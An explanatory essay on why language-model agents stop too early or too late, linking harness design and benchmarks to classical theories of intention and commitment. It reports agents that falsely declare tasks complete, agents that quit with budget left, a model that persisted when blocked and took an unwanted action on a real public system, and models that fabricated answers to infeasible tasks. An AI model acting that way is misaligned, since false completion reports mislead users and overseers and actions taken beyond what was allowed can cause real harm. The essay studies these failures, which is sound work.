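# When language-model agents stop too late or too early, and what classical conditions for dropping a goal can do about it

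## How an agent's run ends, and three ways it ends wrongly

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, choosing actions and reading their results. Typical tasks include fixing a bug in a program and booking a trip under a set of constraints. A chatbot stops after answering each message, but an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at its work, so something other than the user's next message has to determine when it stops. Some agents continue working on tasks that have become impossible or pointless, and others stop with most of an achievable task undone. In the theory of intention, which long predates language models, an agent may drop a goal if it has achieved the goal, if the goal is impossible, or if the reason for the goal no longer holds. Whether these conditions can help people who build agents today depends a good deal on how current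 agents stop.

### The loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the actions specified in that text, keeps the history and can end the run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, includes the control loop, memory layer and retry logic in the harness. It also reports a recurring finding that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does.

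Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the loop for developers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, which are operations such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with text, tool calls or both. The harness runs the calls, adds the results to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. Each pass through this loop is called a turn.

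In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. It then reads two files, and in the third turn it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth turn, it writes that it has fixed the bug and calls no tool. The run ends there because this harness stops when the model replies without a tool call. It would also have stopped if the model had written the same sentence right after the first turn, with three tests still failing.

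The design goes back to ReAct, a 2023 proposal to interleave written reasoning, actions and observations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes it as still the dominant scheme. The loop is so familiar that Chen and colleagues filed only one of the 1,547 papers they classified under it.

The model's only information about the run comes from the history, which is sometimes incomplete. When the history approaches the maximum length the model can read, Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary, and the company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the harness denies a tool call, it adds a rejection message to the history as the call's result. The run continues, and the model has to decide how to respond. According to Anthropic, it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

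### Four ways to stop

Most runs are meant to end with a final answer, and in most harnesses the model decides when it has given one. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined how seventeen widely used agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses for developers) decide whether to continue a run. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model generates, three compute the decision from the program's own state, and the documentation for the remaining one did not make the method clear. The model's signal is most often a reply with no tool call, but it can also be an agreed phrase in the text or a call to a special "finish" tool. Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks by hand for coverage, so these counts don't give a rate for the whole field.

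An agent can also hand back to the user because it needs a decision or has hit something it cannot get past. A person can easily tell "which building do you prefer?" from "done", but a harness that stops on any reply without a tool call treats them the same way. Wang and colleagues read the code of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and found that a text-only reply sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. OpenHands therefore logs a run as completed even if the agent sent that reply halfway through the task. The code has a separate status for an agent that is stuck in a loop or unable to proceed, but a dedicated detector assigns it elsewhere.

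In a third kind of ending, a check in the harness stops the run. Claude Code has a command that lets the user set a completion condition. According to Anthropic, a model checks after each turn whether the condition holds, and another turn starts if it does not. The goal clears when the condition holds, when the checking model judges it impossible to satisfy, or when a turn fails on an error that the user has to fix. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a similar command for Codex, whose stopping conditions include success, an interruption by the user and a blocker that requires the user's input. A check can also work without a model. The example loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) first runs a deterministic test for success, then tests for progress over a window of three steps and hands over to a human if there has been none.

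A run can also end because it reaches its budget, a limit the harness sets on steps, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and by which providers charge), time or money. Among the systems that Wang and colleagues examined, one framework stops by default after 5 iterations and another after 20 steps, while OpenHands allows 500. Anthropic's harness compares spending with the cap only after each response arrives, so a run can exceed the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop. Wang and colleagues describe such limits as a backstop, not as evidence that the task is complete.

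The same caution applies to every other ending. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, states that termination is distinct from success, and its evaluator checks the state of the environment regardless of what the agent declared. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several jobs running at once, ends a run at the main agent's first "finish" call, even if results are still waiting for it, and records the reason for ending separately from the score. A case from Wang and colleagues shows why the reason and the score should be kept separate. In a simulated telephone-support task, the agent had to restore a customer's connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called the "done" tool and the harness stopped.

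### A room for Tuesday

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room for a twenty-person workshop on Tuesday, in an organisation with five buildings. The harness provides one tool that lists the free rooms in a given building and another that books a room, and it allows forty turns. If all goes well, the agent checks two or three buildings, books a room that is large enough and replies with the room number.

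Now suppose that an administrator removes the booking tool while the agent is still searching. When the agent tries to book a room, it gets an error saying that the tool doesn't exist. It goes back to searching, finds a better room in the fourth building, fails to book that one too, and keeps comparing rooms until the fortieth turn. It cannot book a room with its one remaining tool. A message listing the free rooms, explaining that the booking tool was gone, and asking the user to book one would have been more useful than all the searching.

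In another version both tools work, but halfway through the search the user writes that she has cancelled the workshop. The agent reads the message but keeps searching, books a room in the third building and reports success. Every tool call succeeds, and an automatic check for a booking on Tuesday would pass this run, but the room will be empty while other people look for one.

In the last version, nothing changes. The agent lists the rooms in the first building, sees that none is free on Tuesday, and replies that it has finished and that no room is available. It has not checked the other four buildings, and it has more than thirty turns left.

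The agent that keeps searching without a booking tool and the agent that books for a cancelled workshop both show over-persistence, which means pursuing a goal after there is sufficient reason to drop it. The agent that gives up after one building shows premature quitting, which means ending work on a goal that the user still wants and that the agent has not achieved but could achieve within the remaining budget.

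### What only looks like over-persistence

Retrying after a failure is often right. It makes sense when something has changed, or may well have changed, that gives the next attempt a chance of succeeding. If the booking call had timed out, a second call would have been sensible because the server might have recovered. If the tool had rejected the date because of its format, calling again with a corrected date would have been a new attempt. The agent that fixed the tests also changed something between runs. The number of attempts is a poor guide to when to stop, since three calls to a tool that no longer exists are too many, while ten calls to an overloaded server may be fine.

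The unproductive kind is well documented. Albayaydh and colleagues cite work on long software-engineering conversations in which agents increasingly re-read files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed. A harness can catch some of this with a test for lack of progress, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that such a test has to avoid both stopping the agent too early and letting it cycle endlessly. The test would probably miss the agent without a booking tool, because that agent's searches keep turning up new rooms, which a test based on repetition would count as progress.

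Slow work is a separate case. If the room list shows one floor at a time, an agent may need thirty turns to get through five buildings. This may be inefficient, but the user still wants the room and the agent can still get it. From outside, a slow run and a hopeless one can look the same for a long while. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should estimate at each step an upper and a lower bound on the budget it will still need, and raise an alert when completion is unlikely. An agent that did this well could report whether its run was slow or hopeless. In the paper's tests on five frontier agents, general strength correlated only weakly with this skill, at about 0.35.

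Whether an agent has over-persisted also depends on what information has reached it. In Anthropic's harness, if a user's message is still queued when a turn hits the turn limit, it stays in the queue, and the model does not see it in that turn's last call. If the cancellation was still queued when the agent booked the room, the booking is just as useless, but the agent had no reason not to make it. Any fault lies in how messages are delivered. It seems best to count only what is in the agent's history as sufficient reason to stop.

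### What only looks like premature quitting

If the agent had checked all five buildings, its reply that no room is available would have been a justified stop. Nobody can classify a stop from the final message alone, because the same message can follow different amounts of work. A question can also be a justified or an unjustified stop. If the user never said how many people are coming, the agent can reasonably ask her before it starts the search. It has no good reason to ask her whether to try the second building. Under a rule that ends the turn on any reply without a tool call, that question stops the work just as a false "done" would.

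A run can end because the agent stops or because the harness stops it when the budget runs out. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artefacts, reports the two separately. Of its 60 runs, 21 hit the budget and 39 ended because the agent marked the task complete. To test how much the limit had hurt performance, the researchers kept the stated budgets but switched off the forced ending. Some agents then did substantially better, but in general they still fell short of the underlying model's own performance. Tight limits therefore explain only part of the poor results. They cannot explain why one agent submitted a partial file with 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

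Some runs fall in between, because the agent stops before reaching a limit but apparently does so because one is near. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared the limit on its history, a behaviour some developers call "context anxiety". Under the definition above, this is premature quitting whenever the remaining budget would have been enough to finish.

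### What the errors cost

The most obvious cost of over-persistence is money, because every extra turn requires another model call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how a loop can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely if no effective limit covers it. Mainstream frameworks provide limits, but a limit on one part of a program doesn't stop a loop that runs through another part. Over-persistence can also lead to unwanted actions, which are worse than waste. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running work often kept trying when it was blocked, where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user, and that this persistence led to an unwanted action on a real public system.

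Quitting too early leaves work undone, which does modest harm if the agent says so and more if its report hides the fact. A user who reads that no room is available will move the workshop to Wednesday instead of checking the other four buildings. If the agent had said "I have looked at one building so far," she would have lost only a few seconds.

Preventing one error can easily cause the other. An instruction never to give up until the room is booked would have made the third agent go on to the second building, but it would also have made the first agent keep searching without a booking tool. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) starts each task once from a state in which stopping is right and once from a state in which the agent could still do more of the work, so an agent cannot score well merely by stopping early or by never stopping. The stopping rule it tested sharply reduced premature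 endings, though the paper describes this reduction as "not free".

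## When a committed agent may drop a goal

The trade-off between stopping too early and stopping too late predates language models. In the 1980s the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention, unlike a desire, settles what a person will do. Someone who intends to fly tonight has stopped weighing whether to go and can start packing. If she reopened the question every few minutes, she could not build further plans on the intention. People therefore have to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, at least while circumstances stay ordinary, and a theory of intention has to explain when they should reconsider.

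Resistance to reconsidering a goal also helps an agent that has little time to think. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, considers someone who has committed to being at the airport at six. He will try to hail more than one taxi, and if none comes he will walk to a better spot, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift. Because he is committed, he doesn't spend the day wondering whether to be in a café at six instead. The same commitment might also lead him to hijack a bus, which Singh calls over-commitment. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary household robot that commits too little and never brings back the beer its owner sent it to get. The owner's partner meets it on the way and tells it to go home and clean, and just as it is about to start mopping, a friend asks it to clean his car.

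### The persistent goal

The best-known formal account is that of Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, which appeared in 1990. They specify how committed an agent is to a goal by specifying when it can drop the goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates in a form equivalent to this:

```
P-GOAL(x, p)  =  BEL(x, ¬p)
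              ∧  GOAL(x, LATER p)
              ∧  BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),  ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

Here x is the agent and p is a statement whose truth can change over time. In the workshop example, p could be "the user has a room for Tuesday". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "from now on, always". BEL(x, p) means that x believes p. GOAL(x, p) means that p is true in every course of events x has chosen to aim at. LATER p is short for "p is false now and will be true at some point". BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever becomes true, A becomes true earlier or at the same moment.

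An agent has a persistent goal that the user have a room if it believes she doesn't have one yet, has the goal that she will have one later, and won't drop that goal before it believes either that she has a room or that she never will. The last condition concerns the agent's future, so inspecting the agent at a single moment can't establish that its goal is persistent. If the agent quits after one building without either belief, it never had a persistent goal, but searching until turn thirty doesn't prove that it has one, because it could still quit later without either belief.

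Under this strict definition, an agent may not drop a goal merely because it thinks success is unlikely or is unsure whether it has already succeeded. Suppose the booking call times out and the agent doesn't know whether the booking went through. It no longer believes that the user lacks a room, but it doesn't believe that she has one either, so it is still committed to the goal and has to find out whether she does.

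There is also no ground for stopping when the workshop is off. Cohen and Levesque handle this with a relativized persistent goal, which ties the goal to a stated reason q and adds one more belief to the BEFORE clause:

```
P-R-GOAL(x, p, q)  =  BEL(x, ¬p)
                   ∧  GOAL(x, LATER p)
                   ∧  BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q),
                              ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
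```

The reason, q, can be any statement, including one about what another agent believes or wants. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) makes one agent's intentions relative to its beliefs about another agent's intentions, and derives from this a first account of commitments between agents. For an agent that works on a user's behalf, the natural choice of q is "the user still wants this". The agent may drop the goal on this ground only if it believes q is false. If a colleague of the user remarks that the workshop might not happen, the agent might become unsure of q, but doubt alone does not permit it to drop the goal. It could ask the user whether she still wants it done.

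### What the agent may do and what it must do

The definitions so far only prohibit dropping a goal too early. A BEFORE clause requires nothing of an agent once it has acquired one of the listed beliefs. An agent could book the room, believe that it had done so, and keep pursuing the same booking without violating the clause.

Other parts of the theory prevent this. Cohen and Levesque assume that an agent chooses only courses of events that it believes possible, a constraint they call realism. Whatever the agent firmly believes therefore holds in all the courses it has chosen, so BEL(x, p) implies GOAL(x, p). They also assume that goals are consistent, so an agent cannot have both p and ¬p as goals.

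Now suppose the agent comes to believe that the user has her room. By realism, p is then true now in every course of events the agent has chosen. But the goal LATER p, by definition, requires p to be false now in all of those courses, so the agent can no longer have the goal once it has the belief. The argument for impossibility is similar. If the agent believes that p will never be true, then p is never true in any course it has chosen, but LATER p requires p to become true at some point. The agent is therefore required, as well as permitted, to drop a goal it believes is achieved or impossible.

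The argument doesn't work for q, the reason for the goal. If the agent believes that the workshop is off, then the workshop is off in every course of events it has chosen, but it can still choose courses in which the user gets a room. An agent that reads the cancellation and books a room anyway doesn't violate the definition of a relativized persistent goal, which permits the agent to stop but doesn't require it to. A designer who wants the agent to stop has to add a rule, for instance that an agent no longer has the goal once it believes q is false.

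Van Zee and colleagues offer another way to turn the permission into a duty. In their logic, an agent may not intend an action while it believes that one of the action's preconditions is false. Their robot plans to cook on the assumption that friends are coming to dinner, and it should drop the plan if it learns that they are not. However, this rule doesn't distinguish losing the reason for an action from losing the ability to do it. A cancelled workshop and a missing booking tool would both count as failed preconditions, although the user needs a different message in each case.

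An agent that drops a shared goal needs to tell its partner. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, Smith and Cohen describe agents that share a commitment. If one of them discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for it has gone, it is "allowed to drop" the goal but acquires a new one, which is to make the discovery mutually believed. Their later proof of how a team disbands uses stronger wording, saying that the logic requires both members to drop the goal once they both believe the task is done. An agent that finds its booking tool missing is therefore right to stop trying to book, but it fails its partner if it doesn't report the problem.

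### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, take a different route (the initials stand for belief, desire and intention). They don't define intention in terms of goals. They treat it as a basic attitude and then add an axiom for how long it lasts. Their picture of time is also different. The future is a tree whose branches include the agent's choices, "optional" means true on at least one branch, and "inevitable" means true on all of them. Let φ be the condition the agent wants, let ◇φ mean that φ holds now or later, and let I stand for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ come about whatever happens. Their three commitment strategies are then:

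```
AI9a  blind          I → inevitable( I  U  BEL(φ) )
AI9b  single-minded  I → inevitable( I  U  (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) )
AI9c  open-minded    I → inevitable( I  U  (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

The arrow means "implies" and U means "until". A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded or until it no longer believes success is an option. An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded or until it no longer has the goal. Rao and Georgeff use a weak "until" that, like BEFORE, only forbids stopping early, so the intention may last forever if the releasing condition never arrives.

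The duties to stop again come from other axioms. Under axiom AI1, an agent can have something as a goal only if it believes that it is an option, and under AI2 it can intend something only if it has it as a goal. An agent that loses the belief therefore loses the goal and the intention too. An open-minded agent that loses the goal for any reason loses the intention at the same moment, so its permission to stop is also a duty. Believed success is a weaker trigger here than in Cohen and Levesque, because ◇φ is satisfied if φ is true now, so an agent can consistently intend what it already has. Only axiom AI8, under which agents eventually give up every intention, prevents it from doing so forever.

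The two theories also differ over uncertainty, which matters for software that gets vague error messages. Suppose the booking call fails with "request could not be processed", and the agent no longer knows whether booking is possible. Cohen and Levesque's agent has to carry on because it doesn't believe that success is impossible, while Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent has to stop because it may keep a goal only while it believes that success is possible. If these were the only two choices, the first agent would tend to persist too long and the second to quit too early, but a sensible agent would look for more information.

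A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. Because an intention requires believing that success is possible, the agent can never recognise along the way that the task is hopeless. Rao and Georgeff prove that if such an agent must eventually drop every intention, it will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. That belief will be false if the booking tool is gone for good and nobody else books a room. The agent is therefore closer to one that searches for a while and then reports a booking that doesn't exist than to one that keeps going after seeing that it cannot succeed.

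The table applies all five kinds of commitment to the workshop, with "the workshop is going ahead" as the reason q.

| What the agent now believes | Persistent goal | Relativized persistent goal | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has her room | must drop | must drop | may drop, and eventually must | may drop, and eventually must | may drop, and eventually must |
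| Nobody can get her a room | must drop | must drop | cannot come to believe this | must drop | must drop |
| The workshop is off, but rooms are free | may not drop | may drop | may not drop | may not drop | must drop if it gives up the goal |
| One building is full, and four may have rooms | may not drop | may not drop | may not drop | may not drop | must drop if it gives up the goal |

The last column gives an appealing result in the third row and a much less appealing one in the fourth. Rao and Georgeff don't specify when an agent may drop a goal, so an open-minded agent can give up on the room after one building as long as it also drops the goal. They describe an agent with a relativized commitment as competent (its beliefs are true) and open-minded, but a relativized goal sets a stricter condition. Somebody has to state the reason for the goal, and the agent has to believe that reason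 is false before it can drop the goal on those grounds. A relativized goal seems the better model for an agent that works for someone else, because the user decides whether she wants the room and the agent should not be free to drop the goal for her.

### Means and ends

Rao and Georgeff's φ can describe an action or a state of the world, so their axioms cover commitment to a means as well as to an end. In the workshop example, the end is that the user has a suitable room, and one means is to call the booking tool. When the tool disappears, calling it becomes impossible and the agent must stop trying. The end may still be achievable, because the user could book the room herself if the agent sent her the list.

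Confusing a means with its end leads agents to stop both too early and too late. The agent that gives up after one building has good evidence that one means, a room in that building, has failed, but it treats this as evidence that the end is impossible. The agent that books a room for a cancelled workshop continues to pursue the means after the end no longer has a purpose.

Rao and Georgeff single out as "particularly interesting" an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. Such an agent can change its goals, but once it has chosen a way to achieve one, it doesn't reconsider that choice. This saves deliberation, but the agent could complete a booking after dropping the goal that the booking served. Singh's account of commitment leads him to the opposite principle, that a rational agent ought not to be more committed to its means than to its ends. His principle looks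 safer for an agent acting on a user's instructions, because when the user cancels a goal, the agent should also drop every step that served it.

### Singh's objections and Creel's repair

Singh doubts that Cohen and Levesque give the right grounds for dropping a goal. His example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe hasn't been to Mars and doesn't think the trip is impossible. He wanted to go so that he would appear in the history books as a pioneer, and that still appeals to him. None of the grounds applies, yet it seems reasonable for Joe to drop the goal.

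One reply is that Joe's reason was incomplete. If q had been "going would make me famous, and the training is bearable", he could have dropped the goal when he learned about the training. The definition allows this, because q can include any number of conditions. But whoever writes q has to think of the training in advance, and nobody can list every discovery that would make a goal not worth pursuing.

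Singh considers a broader repair, which would let an agent drop a goal when success would take too much effort as well as when it is impossible. He argues that this reduces to the maxim that an agent should intend something as long as doing so is useful. The maxim is true but empty, and an agent that followed it would have to reconsider its intentions at every moment, which intentions are meant to prevent. He proposes instead that each commitment have a size, set when the agent adopts the intention and equal to the benefit it expects. The agent then does not reconsider the intention until it has put in well over that amount of effort or has tried all the low-effort, low-risk means it knows. This resembles the limit that a harness typically sets for a whole run, except that each goal has its own limit, based on what the goal is worth.

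In a separate critique, which Creel recounts, Singh attacks Cohen and Levesque's theorem about persistence. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal, believes the goal achieved only if it is, and doesn't come to believe it impossible before dropping it. Cohen and Levesque also assume that no agent persists forever, so the agent must eventually drop the goal. It may do so only when it believes the goal achieved or impossible, and the premises rule out impossible. It will therefore believe the goal achieved, and it will be right. Singh's example is the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, stand on top of Mount Everest. If Singh has this goal and meets the theorem's conditions, Kohl will get there even if neither of them tries to make it happen.

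The absurd result arises because the theory allows pursuit to end only in success. Real agents can also run out of budget. When the harness ends a run at the fortieth turn, the agent has lost the chance to pursue its goal but hasn't dropped it in Cohen and Levesque's sense.

Creel's repair replaces the assumption that no agent keeps a goal forever with two assumptions about intentions. The first is that an agent does not hold forever what Creel calls a weak intention, a commitment to bring something about, with or without a plan. The second is that the agent eventually forms a plan that it expects to work right away, unless it comes to believe success is impossible. Creel concedes that the first assumption alone may still permit theorems like the original, and relies on the second to rule out success without effort. The repair deals with procrastination but doesn't help Joe, because Creel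 keeps the definition of a persistent goal and so the same grounds for dropping one.

Two smaller repairs are more useful for deciding when to stop. Singh points out that, under the original definitions, an agent cannot intend to do what it has just done, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is false. An agent that had just run the tests could not intend to run them again. Creel solves this by attaching an expected outcome to each action. A woodcutter can intend one chop after another because each should leave the trunk thinner. This formally distinguishes a sensible retry from mere repetition. An agent may intend to call an overloaded server again because the booking it expects has not happened yet, but it cannot intend to reread a file if it expects to get only what it already has.

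The other repair concerns agents without a complete plan. Singh imagines a cafeteria worker with one order for tea and one for coffee, who picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour. The original theory requires him to believe in advance that he is about to carry out the whole sequence, so under that theory he doesn't intend to serve either drink. Under Creel's weak intention, he is committed to serving both. The same holds for an agent that has promised a room but doesn't know which one. If its attempt to book in the second building fails, it no longer has a plan, but it stays committed until it believes that no room can be found.

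### Belief and truth

Cohen and Levesque's grounds for dropping a goal all concern what the agent believes. Rao and Georgeff's do too, except that their open-minded agent may also stop when it no longer has the goal. If an agent wrongly believes that it has booked a room, it must stop under Cohen and Levesque's axioms. If the booking tool is gone but the agent doesn't know this because it hasn't yet tried to use it, the agent has no ground for stopping.

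An agent can therefore stop wrongly for two different reasons. The telephone-support agent that declared its task done while the connection was still far too slow may have believed it had met the target. If so, it dropped the goal correctly given a false belief, and better measurement or better reading of the result would help. Or it may have known the speed was too low and stopped anyway. In that case it was not committed to the goal, and better measurement would not help.

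The theories offer little help with false beliefs. Cohen and Levesque call an agent competent about a statement if it believes the statement only when it is true. Rao and Georgeff state a similar axiom for beliefs in general, but admit that real agents will often struggle to satisfy it. Neither theory includes a standard of evidence. Their axioms require an agent's beliefs to be consistent and to include both their logical consequences and correct beliefs about what the agent believes. An agent that looked at one building and concluded that the whole organisation had no free room would meet all these requirements. Using the impossibility condition in practice therefore requires an additional rule for how much checking justifies the belief that a goal is impossible.

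### A specification, and the problem of belief in a language model

No real agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs, so the axioms cannot describe one exactly. Cohen and Levesque instead offer their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. Smith and Cohen describe their formulas as a specification, not as something the agents should manipulate, and Creel says the same of his revised theory. Designers can use the conditions to decide how an agent should behave, and testers to decide what to check, without building the logic into the agent.

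Designers have built systems on this basis, including one for industrial robotics and one for teams of software agents. A recent example is Eva (Cohen and Galescu, 2023), a dialogue system that follows the 1990 conditions for giving up goals. In one conversation, a user asks about Covid vaccination centres. Eva infers that she wants a vaccination and asks the pharmacy whether it has any vaccine, because the plan cannot succeed without it. It then asks the user's age, and when she asks why, it looks up the plan and replies that it needs to determine whether she is eligible. A neural language model translates her words into logical formulas, but a separate reasoning program stores the beliefs, goals and intentions as explicit expressions. If Eva gave up on the appointment, its developers could look up the belief that led it to do so.

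An agent built on a language model usually has no such store of beliefs. It has a history of text and a model that produces the next piece. Creel quotes a test from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps to predict or repair the machine. This test can justify using the word "belief" for an agent, but it doesn't specify which fact about the agent should count as the belief.

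A tester could use what the model writes as evidence of its beliefs and goals. If it writes "the booking tool no longer exists", the tester can record that as a belief, but the sentence may have little influence on the model's next action. A promise such as "I will keep going until I have a room" is even weaker evidence of a persistent goal, because the BEFORE clause concerns what the agent will do, and Creel notes that an agent may misunderstand its own commitments.

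We could also define an agent's belief as whatever would best explain its actions. An agent that keeps searching for a room would then count as believing that it can still get one, whatever it has written. This makes the theory impossible to test. Nobody could show that an agent had broken the duty to stop, because carrying on would itself prove that it lacked the belief that requires stopping.

A tester can also ignore the model's beliefs and judge from the history whether the agent had sufficient reason to stop, such as a clear error message or a cancellation. This is easy to check from outside, but it shows only what evidence the agent had, and the agent may have misread it.

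It seems best to use all of these for different purposes. The history shows whether the agent had reason to stop, a direct question to the model shows whether it recognised that reason, and its next actions show whether it complied. Suppose the history contains the error about the missing tool. If the model, when asked, answers that it can still make the booking, it has failed to recognise the reason to stop. If it answers that booking is impossible and then opens the list for the fourth building to find something better to book, it has recognised the reason but failed to act on it. Cohen and Levesque's axioms rule out this combination for any agent they describe.

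## Recognising that a task cannot be done

An agent can drop a hopeless goal for the right reason only if it recognises that the goal is hopeless. To measure how often agents recognise this, a tester needs infeasible tasks, which the agent cannot complete with the tools and information it has. Infeasibility is hard to certify, because even after a hundred failures the agent might find another way on its next attempt and show that the task is feasible.

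### Taking away the tools that every success used

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai et al., 2026) describes FeasiGen, a procedure that automatically turns feasible tasks into infeasible ones. Earlier test sets relied on people to write or filter infeasible tasks by hand, but with FeasiGen people check only a sample.

The researchers started with 2,327 tasks from four existing test sets, each task with a fixed list of tools. BFCL, StableToolBench and API-Bank mainly test whether a model calls the right functions. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and changes records over many turns. The fixed list matters because an agent that could look for new tools online might find substitutes for the ones the researchers removed.

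Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then attempted the tasks. For each task, the researchers kept the successful runs, listed the tools that each run used, and removed the tools that all the runs had in common:

```
S_j  =  the set of tools used in model j's successful run
C    =  S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ S_3
T′   =  T \ C
```

T is the original list of tools, C is the set that the procedure treats as critical, and T′ is the list that the tested agent gets. Suppose the workshop agent also had a campus map and a calendar. Three models might all use the room list and the booking tool, with one also using the map and another the calendar. FeasiGen would remove the room list and the booking tool and leave the map and the calendar.

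This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two people with experience building agents then judged whether any remaining tool could complete the task in 283 of these cases. After settling their disagreements, they confirmed 268 (94.7%) as infeasible.

### Why three successes don't prove a need

An indispensable tool appears in every successful run, so the intersection will contain it. But the intersection can also contain tools that all three models happened to choose. Further successful runs can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. To make a task infeasible, the researchers have to block every possible route to success, including routes that no model took, and three runs cannot establish that they have. The models may also share habits, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that a tool is indispensable.

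In eight of the 15 tasks that failed the human check, the agent still had a substitute for the missing tool. One task lost its dictionary, for instance, but kept an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two others, the request already contained what the missing tool would have looked up, such as a customer's user ID. The annotators gave no clear reason for the remaining five. The benchmark would mark an agent wrong for correctly carrying on with such a task. If the sample is representative, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks have this flaw, which could raise a model's measured error rate by about five percentage points at most.

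Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks that all the models had completed, which left 107 of τ-bench's 165 tasks. Yet in the later evaluation GPT-5.5 completed only 32 of the 165 (19.4%). Presumably the earlier runs used a different prompt, more attempts or a looser standard of success. A looser standard would be a problem, because we can learn little about what success requires from the tools that unsuccessful runs share.

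### Recognition on request

The main measure is the false continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks that the agent judges feasible and continues. Cheng and colleagues tested nine models and averaged each model's rates over the four test sets. The table also gives each model's success on the original tasks and its average token use, in thousands, on infeasible tasks.

| Model | Success on original tasks (%) | False continue rate (%) | The same, τ-bench only (%) | Tokens if it stopped | Tokens if it went on |
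|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1 | 24.3 | 25.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.0 | 44.7 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2 | 48.9 | 78.5 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6 | 54.6 | 93.5 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 55.4 | 99.1 | 3.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 86.0 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.4 | 61.1 | 91.6 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
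| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9 | 73.9 | 97.2 | 1.8 | 8.9 |

These errors occurred even though the prompt told every model to assess feasibility first, to reply with the word STOP and the missing item if a required tool was unavailable, and not to fill the gap from its own knowledge. The test therefore measures whether a model recognises an infeasible task when asked to check, whereas an agent in ordinary use usually has to check without being told.

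Most models did much worse on τ-bench than elsewhere, though GPT-OSS-120B's rate was about the same as its average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued with 106 of the 107 infeasible tasks there. Cheng and colleagues suggest that long chains of dependent steps make a missing tool harder to notice.

Runs in which the agent continued used, on average, between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as runs in which it stopped. The two averages come from different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks. The token counts are also small because no run lasted more than ten turns, and an agent that works for hours could waste far more.

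The researchers checked 100 cases of "going on" by hand, and in 91 the model had simply given an answer without the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised the public test sets. This is plausible, but for every model, their count of infeasible tasks "correctly completed" equals the count of all false continues, so we can't tell from it how many of the answers were right.

Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a chain of thought before it replies, lowered the false continue rate of two of the three Qwen models compared. The rate fell by 14.6 percentage points for both the 35B and 122B models, but rose from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to offer extra help, such as outside services the user could try, where it otherwise said briefly that it had no suitable tool. The scoring checks for an explicit refusal, so some of these replies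 may count as errors because of their wording.

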